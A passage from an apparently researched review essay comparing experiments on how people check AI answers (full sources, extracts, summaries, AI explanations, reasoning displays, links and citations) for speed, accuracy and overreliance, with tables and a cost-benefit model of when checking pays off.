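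The result is limited in two other ways. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and professionals might be less willing to accept an explanation. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the supporting material, so the figures cover only cases where participants did look at it.

### Answers that combine several facts

Three passages can be enough to check where a study took place, but they may not contain all the evidence needed to check a list of threats or a summary of findings. Irons and colleagues therefore compared short factual answers with answers that required synthesis of several parts of the article.

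For short answers, the type of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that needed synthesis, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

The two shortened versions seem to have failed in opposite ways on the complex answers. Compared with readers of the full article, readers given explanations accepted these answers much more often, and readers given passages accepted them less often. Irons and colleagues suggest that people reject an answer when they can't confirm it from the passages, and accept it when an explanation lets them skip a difficult check. They call this analysis exploratory, and it compares only two short fields with three complex ones.

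Rejecting an answer for lack of evidence is sensible when the extract is incomplete. Unlike the students in Alt and colleagues' study, these participants couldn't answer "can't decide", so they could only express doubt by answering "incorrect". The passages group may have rejected some right answers because they couldn't tell whether those answers were right.

### Summaries of web pages

A summary can cover a whole document, but the reader has to trust that the model left out nothing important. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, tested this with 200 online workers and 120 statements from PolitiFact. Each statement came with a list of web pages. When they clicked on a result, half the workers saw the full page and the other half saw a bullet-point summary by Llama-3-8B, a small open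 model from Meta. The prompt called for points related to the statement, not a verdict.

Workers rated each statement on PolitiFact's six-level scale, from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Those who read full pages and those who read summaries each matched the experts' exact rating in 31% of cases, compared with 17% for random guessing. Ratings were off by an average of 1.27 levels with full pages and 1.30 with summaries. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.17 levels in favour of full pages to 0.11 in favour of summaries, so any loss of accuracy from summarising is probably small.

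The time saving was also small. The 600 judgements in each group took 23.67 hours with full pages and 20.50 hours with summaries, or 142 and 123 seconds per judgement. Workers with summaries could therefore complete about 15% more judgements in the same time, as Roitero and colleagues also calculate in their results. But they write in their conclusion that workers completed "nearly double the number of judgments". That is incompatible with the times they report, because at double the output the 600 judgements would have taken about 12 hours.

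Most workers opened only one page per statement, which may explain why shortening the pages saved so little. This habit also limits what the study can show about accuracy, because a worker who forms an opinion from the search snippets and glances at one page loses little when a summary replaces that page. Both groups were inaccurate, rating about three quarters of the "Pants on Fire" statements as more truthful than the experts had.

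Summaries made workers agree with one another more, but not rate more accurately. This matters when a platform combines several people's ratings, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most voters share. With five workers per statement, taking the most common rating raised accuracy from 31% to 42% with full pages, but only to 38% with summaries. The difference between 42% and 38% isn't significant with 120 statements, but it is a reason to test summaries on combined ratings as well as individual ones.

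### Explanations from ChatGPT

An earlier experiment found that explanations save time but make people worse at catching errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations.

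People were right 59% of the time when they saw only the claim, 73% when they also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and 74% when they saw ChatGPT's explanation instead. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation. The paragraphs averaged 188 words each, so reading all ten at four words a second would take almost eight minutes. Most people must have skimmed, helped by an interface that highlighted keywords.

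ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, so someone who always agreed with it would have done slightly better than the people who read its explanations and then decided for themselves.

Si and colleagues also tested two remedies. One group saw the passages and the explanation together. Another saw two explanations side by side, one that ChatGPT was prompted to write arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false. The table separates the claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict from those where it gave the wrong one.

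| What readers saw | Source text shown | One AI verdict shown | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | No | No | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | Yes | No | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | Yes | Yes | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No | No | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, readers were less accurate with its explanation than with no evidence. The missing source text doesn't seem to be the main reason, because people who saw arguments for both verdicts had no source text either and did much better. Restoring the source text while keeping the verdict raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, which could be chance. Readers were least accurate on these claims in the two versions with a single AI verdict.

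That comparison rests on little data. Each group had 16 people, and each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so there were about 70 judgements per row. These claims were probably also harder. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68% when the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, and people reading those paragraphs would have lacked the same evidence. Even the best figure in the last column is only slightly better than chance.

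Showing readers arguments for both verdicts reduced overreliance, but it also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right, because readers had to work out which side to believe. Weighting accuracy when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong by how often each occurred gives about 69% overall, below the 74% for a single explanation. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but the argument for it repeated "third" and attributed it to Wikipedia, so a reader without the source could only guess which number was right.

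Showing the passages and the explanation together gives about 77% accuracy by the same weighting, but people read both, which took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the passages alone.

When readers of a single explanation caught an error, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery. Newer models make such obvious mistakes less often, so readers may have fewer clues when the verdict is wrong.

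### Links from the text to the data

A tool can also save time without removing any text or suggesting a verdict. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that has a language model write references to a data table instead of copying the numbers. A program then fills in the values. Readers who hover over a number in the finished text see which cell it came from.

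In the test, 60 people checked summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. Each person judged four summaries, two with links and two without. Some summaries contained one wrong number. The researchers created these errors by pointing a reference at a different cell whose value differed by at most two. Mistakes that small are hard to notice without looking up the correct cell.

People took about 20% less time on average to judge a summary with links, and they found errors as often as they did without links. They also felt slightly more confident and rated the task as easier. The links shorten the search for a number, but readers still have to make the comparison themselves.

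The method works better for numbers in a trusted table than for ordinary prose. In a separate check, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right cell, but the words around a number can still be wrong. For example, a correct link to a player's 30 points doesn't show that the player led the team. For prose sources, the closest equivalent is a citation that opens at the exact supporting sentence.

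### The timed experiments side by side

The next table lists the conditions with published times and, for links, the published time saving. The times are comparable only within each study, because checking a single extracted answer takes less work than rating a political statement from web pages. The last column gives accuracy on cases where the AI's answer or verdict was wrong. The people who read Si and colleagues' ten passages didn't see the AI's verdict, but their figure covers the same claims it got wrong.

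| Study | What readers saw | Seconds per judgement | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% |
| | Three passages | 33 | 83% | 81% |
| | Explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% |
| Roitero and colleagues | Full web pages | 142 | 31% (six levels) | No AI verdict |
| | Summaries | 123 | 31% (six levels) | No AI verdict |
| Si and colleagues | Ten passages | 152 | 73% | 54% |
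| | Explanation | 61 | 74% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | about 160 | about 77% | 43% |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Text with links | 20% less than without links | Same as without links | Same as without links |

Explanations saved the most time, 45% in one study and 60% in the other, but in both studies readers missed more errors. Extracts, summaries and links saved 13% to 28%, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. None of these experiments tested an ordered list of sentences with a button to show more. Such a list is a form of extract, because its sentences come unchanged from the source.

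### Explanations under better conditions

Poor explanations might account for some of the trouble, so it helps to test ones written by people. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a fact-checking tool on 406 people, including journalists. Every version showed a news item with an AI rating of its truthfulness, and the first showed nothing else. The second highlighted check-worthy claims and emotional language and gave a readability score. The third added a written justification based on the work of experts at Snopes, to imitate what an ideal system would produce.

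Crowdworkers and journalists both had higher median accuracy with the written justifications, but their individual results also varied more. Overall, explanations made the tool seem clearer and more useful, but they did not consistently improve performance and sometimes led to overconfidence.

According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, participants also often asked for details about the source's credibility, the publication date and the citations, which the explanations didn't provide. These details would help a reader assess the evidence directly instead of the AI's argument about it.

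### Showing the model's reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This could help readers check the answer, since an error in one step might mean the conclusion is wrong. But the text doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, and following it takes extra reading.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test with AI help. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw a summary of its reasoning beside the answer, and some saw the full reasoning first. The summaries increased trust but left performance unchanged. Full reasoning from an open model that wrote at length made performance worse. All groups greatly overestimated how well they had done.

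In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve alone, and half of the answers were wrong. Each version of the study had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
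|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw the answer alone, at 47%, compared with 42% with full reasoning. Full reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that displaying reasoning increases false trust, when compared with showing the answer alone.

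Showing participants arguments for and against the answer led to the fewest wrong acceptances, as Si and colleagues also found. But the fall from 54% to 47% could be chance, because each version had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Participants found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards to defend that answer.

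People's preferences were also a poor guide to accuracy in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). The researchers showed 50 people the same solutions in six formats, and some solutions had an error inserted into one step. The most popular format, which sets out a plan and then carries it out, got 26% of the votes. With it, people located 57% of the inserted errors and raised false alarms on 19% of correct solutions. A plain sequence of steps got 22% of the votes, but with it people located 95% of the errors and raised false alarms on 8% of correct solutions.

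These percentages are based on few judgments, because each person judged only one problem per format in the error test. The errors in factual questions also appeared in just two of the six formats, so the formats weren't all tested on the same mistakes. The study is better evidence that preference and performance can differ than that one format is best.

Tone also affects whether people accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. People accepted 94% of the answers when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it contained a flaw, such as a statement that Miami is in California. Accepting the Miami answer wasn't a mistake, because it was right even when the reasoning was flawed. A closing sentence that expressed confidence or doubt made a slightly larger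 difference, although it contained no evidence. People accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence and 84% after a hesitant one.

### What readers give up for speed

The balance between time, missed errors and false alarms depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, it was wrong 30% of the time, a higher error rate than many tools would have. The next table applies the experiment's rates of catching errors and accepting right answers to 1,000 answers, only 50 of them wrong. It also includes someone who accepts every answer without checking.

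| Per 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong | Full article | Three passages | Explanation | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 13 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected | 87 | 151 | 18 | 0 |
| Correct judgements | 90% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| Hours of work | 12.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 0 |

Readers given explanations now have the highest overall accuracy, but they still miss three fifths of the errors, and seven hours of work barely improves on not checking. At these rates, they are more accurate overall than readers given the full article whenever fewer than about 18% of the answers are wrong. Explanations will therefore look better by overall accuracy as AI systems improve, even if readers get no better at catching the remaining errors. Readers might even get worse at it, because people who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one.

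Someone testing a checking tool should therefore report separately how many wrong answers readers accept and how many right ones they reject. Irons and colleagues relate their result to older research on automation, which found that help with gathering information usually improved people's work, while help with the decision made them less able to notice errors. Ranked evidence, extracts and links help with gathering information. A summary does too if it leaves out the verdict, though readers can't see what else the model left out.

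The drawback of extracts is that readers reject 151 right answers. A checker can recover most of those by looking up every rejected answer, about 191 in all, in the full article. This would take another 2.4 hours and bring the total to 11.6, still less than the 12.7 hours for using the full article throughout. The second check would also accept some wrong answers. If it worked at the same rates and independently of the first, about 20 wrong answers would get through in total, compared with 13 for the full article and 30 for the explanation.

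## Do people read the evidence when nobody makes them?

Ranking only helps people who read the evidence. In the timed experiments, people who read three short passages caught about 81% of wrong answers, but outside an experiment they could have accepted those answers without reading anything. Suppose 1,000 people each get a wrong answer, 26% of them open the evidence, and the rest accept the answer. At the 81% detection rate, they would catch about 211 errors. A ranking so good that every reader noticed the error would raise this to 260. If 64% opened the evidence, they would catch about 518 with the same ranking as before. Both opening rates come from experiments described below.

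### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to decide whether to rely on an AI fact-checker. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and Full Fact. Each claim came with a verdict from a mid-sized open model and the model's certainty as a percentage. People could click on either of two boxes to open a short evidence passage in the same window. They had five minutes per claim to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

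Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim they judged, and only three never opened any. Written explanations lowered the share who opened both every time. It was 83% in the group that saw only the verdict and the model's certainty, 57% in the group that also got an explanation of the verdict, and 55% in the group that also got an explanation of the model's uncertainty.

People who opened fewer passages may still have seen as much evidence, because the explanations quoted from the passages. For example, one claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The explanation of the verdict quoted the decisive evidence, that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. People who read this had less reason to open the passage, though they had to trust the AI to quote it in context.

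People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose a decision is good if the person uses a right verdict or asks for more research on a wrong one. By this measure, 69% of decisions were good, and the rate was 68% to 70% in each group, so the people who opened the most evidence decided no better than the others. The measure is a little harsh, since more research can be sensible even when the verdict turns out to be right.

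*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, adds that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% of the time when they said they hadn't. The comparison doesn't show how many of the extra disagreements with the AI were correct.

Warren and colleagues did not set out to make people read the evidence. In an early version, pilot participants judged whether the claim itself was true, with no time limit, and often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. Other parts of the design probably encouraged people to open the passages. The instructions explained the evidence boxes, and after every claim people had to say what they based their decision on, with "evidence" as one option.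 The researchers also excluded 22 people who failed more than one attention or memory check.

### Links to other pages

People open evidence much less often when it is behind a link. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Four of the answers each came with three links to real web pages. People clicked at least one link 26% of the time when an answer had them. The rate ranged from 22% to 28% depending on whether the answer was right and whether it included an explanation.

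Clicking seems to depend heavily on the person. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked every time and accounted for 57% of the cases with a click. If everyone had had the same 26% chance of clicking each time, about 93 people would never have clicked and only one or two would have clicked every time.

People who clicked spent 2.1 minutes on a question and got 60% right, compared with 1.1 minutes and 49% for people who didn't click. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% right, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Some of this difference may come from more careful people choosing to click. People who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate. Many evidently opened a page without finding the sentence that mattered, and ranking could make that sentence easier to find.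 Many people also stop at one page, like the crowd workers who rated political statements.

### Looking somewhere else

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer that included links. The answer was right for three questions and wrong for three. A button opened Google results for the question, and people could also use any other source.

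Eighty-two people opened at least one web page other than a chatbot or an AI summary for every one of the six questions, 54 did so for some of them, and 63 for none. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of these pages. Even people who checked every answer mostly looked for other sources instead of reading the evidence the chatbot offered.

Searching elsewhere instead of reading the chatbot's citations can be sensible. Participants most often said they chose an answer because several sources agreed, and a page the chatbot picked is a poor independent check on the chatbot. But they were checking whether the answer was true, not whether its citation supported it. Ordering the chatbot's evidence better would not help someone who goes straight to Google.

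Opening more ordinary pages didn't predict better answers. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, so a single page could easily confirm a mistake. For example, one question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. The chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranks Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but the study doesn't show that the tools were the reason.

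People also didn't check more when the chatbot was wrong. They were more likely to open ordinary pages if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. Kim and colleagues' participants also clicked on links about as often for right answers as for wrong ones (28% for both when there was no explanation). If people can't tell which answers need checking, they will spend much of their effort on answers that are right.

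These people may have checked more than most, because they had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing. Most of those who started the survey quit when asked to install it. The count of ordinary pages includes search results pages, which some people may only have glanced at.

### Citations that nobody checks

Readers may trust an answer because it has a citation, without looking at the citation. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, each shown as a number. Participants could point the mouse at a number to see the address of a web page. Some participants got relevant addresses, and others got random ones taken from other people's questions.

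People pointed at a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did so at least once. The study counts this as checking, but pointing at a citation reveals only an address, so the figures don't show whether anyone read the cited pages.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the published tests are less clear on this. Answers with random citations were rated lower than answers with relevant ones. When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for uncited answers. Still, a random citation looks the same as a relevant one to people who never check it, so it should reassure them just as much.

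Checking was associated with lower trust, as it was in the study by Yazan and colleagues. People may check because they have doubts, or they may have doubts because the address they find looks irrelevant, and the study can't separate these explanations. Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less, but their trust figures contradict each other. They report a positive correlation between trusting the AI and following its advice across all participants (0.43), but negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for both results to be correct.

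### Friction or the task?

| Study | What counted as checking | Did it at least once | Did it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Pointing at a citation to see a web address | 42% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening at least one linked page | 39% | 15% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening an ordinary web page | 68% | 41% |
| Warren and colleagues | Opening evidence in the same window | 99% | 64% (both passages) |

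Warren and colleagues suggest that putting the evidence in the same window reduced the effort of reading it. That probably helped, because a short passage beside the claim takes less effort to read than a web page of unknown length, and people can see this before they click.

But effort can't explain all of the difference. Pointing at a number took the least effort of anything in the table, yet people did it for only one answer in ten. Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller study of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT. The links again led to outside pages, but people clicked in 64% of cases instead of 26%. They knew researchers were watching and had been asked not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only outside evidence.

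The tasks also gave people different reasons to read the evidence. Ding and colleagues asked only how much people trusted an answer. Warren and colleagues asked people to imagine they were about to publish a verdict, which makes reading the evidence an obvious part of the job. They mention this difference as another possible explanation, but point out that people in an earlier experiment opened links only about 7% of the time, even for health questions.

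None of these experiments tested the same evidence in the same task both behind a link and in the window, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the effort of opening a link. The 38-point gap between Kim and colleagues' two studies suggests that the situation can matter as much as how easy the evidence is to reach.

### When doubt doesn't change the text

Making people more sceptical may not change what they do with an AI's text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PaperTrail* with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of the papers against criticism. They could ask an AI questions about the papers.

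For one text, participants used an ordinary interface, which showed the source passage when they clicked on a citation. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits the AI's answers into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the papers. It also marks claims without support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
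| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but people edited the drafts no more than before. The researchers had advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each text, and more than half mentioned lack of time. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and check less. Others complained that the system was "excruciatingly slow" or too cluttered for a laptop screen, with windows that showed only a line or two. Another didn't believe everything the AI said but thought it was "close enough to complete the task at hand".

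However, the amount of editing is a weak measure of checking. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct has no reason to change it, and one participant questioned the AI about the accuracy of its answers without editing the text. A single corrected number may also matter more than a rewritten paragraph. Lower trust did not lead to more rewriting in the experiment, but people may still have read the evidence and caught errors.

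The researchers also left out 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some had rushed through without using the tools or typed gibberish, and others said slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding them makes sense when testing whether the display helps people who use it, but an organisation that installed such a tool would have users like these too.

### People who check for a living

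The NASA researchers knew how to read a paper, but they had little time and the text wasn't their own. Researchers also skip checks in their own writing. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about their citation habits, and 41.5% of the 94 who gave valid answers admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Checking the details of a reference is much quicker than checking whether its content supports a claim.

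Professional fact-checkers have stronger reasons to read the evidence, because they publish their verdicts and have to defend them. The expert quoted at the beginning wanted to verify everything by consulting the sources, a very different habit from that of most people in these experiments. None of the experiments in the table tested fact-checkers at work, so the opening rates are weak evidence of how often fact-checkers in newsrooms open the evidence.

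The experiments also left out information that professionals need. Warren and colleagues write that source credibility is a critical part of fact-checkers' decisions, but they hid the sources' names so that people's opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results. Even the crowd workers wanted the names. Some tried to guess a source's quality from its style, and some found passages with statistics more credible without knowing where the numbers came from. A ranked list of sentences without their sources would encourage the same guessing.

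### When is checking worth the effort?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that checking cost their participants more effort than it seemed to be worth. Other researchers have also described reliance on AI as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simple version, a person checks an answer if

q × d × L > c.

Here q is how likely the answer seems to be wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the effort of checking. If L and c are both measured in time, checking is worthwhile when q is greater than c / (d × L). The next table uses an assumed value of 0.8 for d.

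| Loss from a wrong answer | Read three sentences (15 seconds) | Open a link (1 minute) | Read an article (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Check if an error seems at least 31% likely | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| 10 hours | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |

Someone who thinks one answer in ten is wrong, and who would lose 30 minutes by accepting a wrong one, should read three sentences or open a link, but not read a whole article. If they would lose only a minute, they shouldn't check at all, however good the ranking is.

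Several of the results fit this account. Readers gain less from opening the evidence when an explanation already quotes it. People who trust chatbots expect fewer errors, so they check less. Kim and colleagues paid a flat fee, so participants lost no money by answering wrongly, but each click took them about a minute. Yazan and colleagues paid a 10 pence bonus for accuracy, which was as much as participants earned in 29 seconds at their hourly rate.

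Many people, however, checked every answer or none. If they weighed the effort of checking each answer against the chance of an error, we would expect more of them to check some answers and skip others. Their general trust in chatbots might determine how likely they think an error is, whatever the question, but then this explanation adds little to the observation that some people tend to check and others don't. PaperTrail's participants also rated their workload almost the same with both interfaces (4.10 and 4.12), which weakens the idea that the extra effort stopped them from acting on their doubts.

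The account can also explain nearly any result afterwards. If people ignore an easy check, as with the web addresses in Ding and colleagues' experiment, one can say that they expected to gain little from it. A fair test would have to vary the effort required or the stakes, and predict beforehand how checking would change.

Ranked evidence should lead more people to check, and on weaker suspicions, because the decisive sentences take only seconds to read. For this to happen, people need to know the evidence is short before they decide whether to read it. They can't know that from a link labelled "sources", which looks the same whether it leads to three ranked sentences or a 40-page report. The interface would have to show the top sentence beside the answer or include the length of the evidence in the link.

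Alt and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this prediction. Their students rarely read more than they needed to, but in every ranking trial the top sentence was already on the screen, and there was no AI verdict to accept instead of reading. The result shows that people can use ranked evidence well once they are reading it, but not that ranking would get people to start reading, such as the 189 who never clicked on a link.
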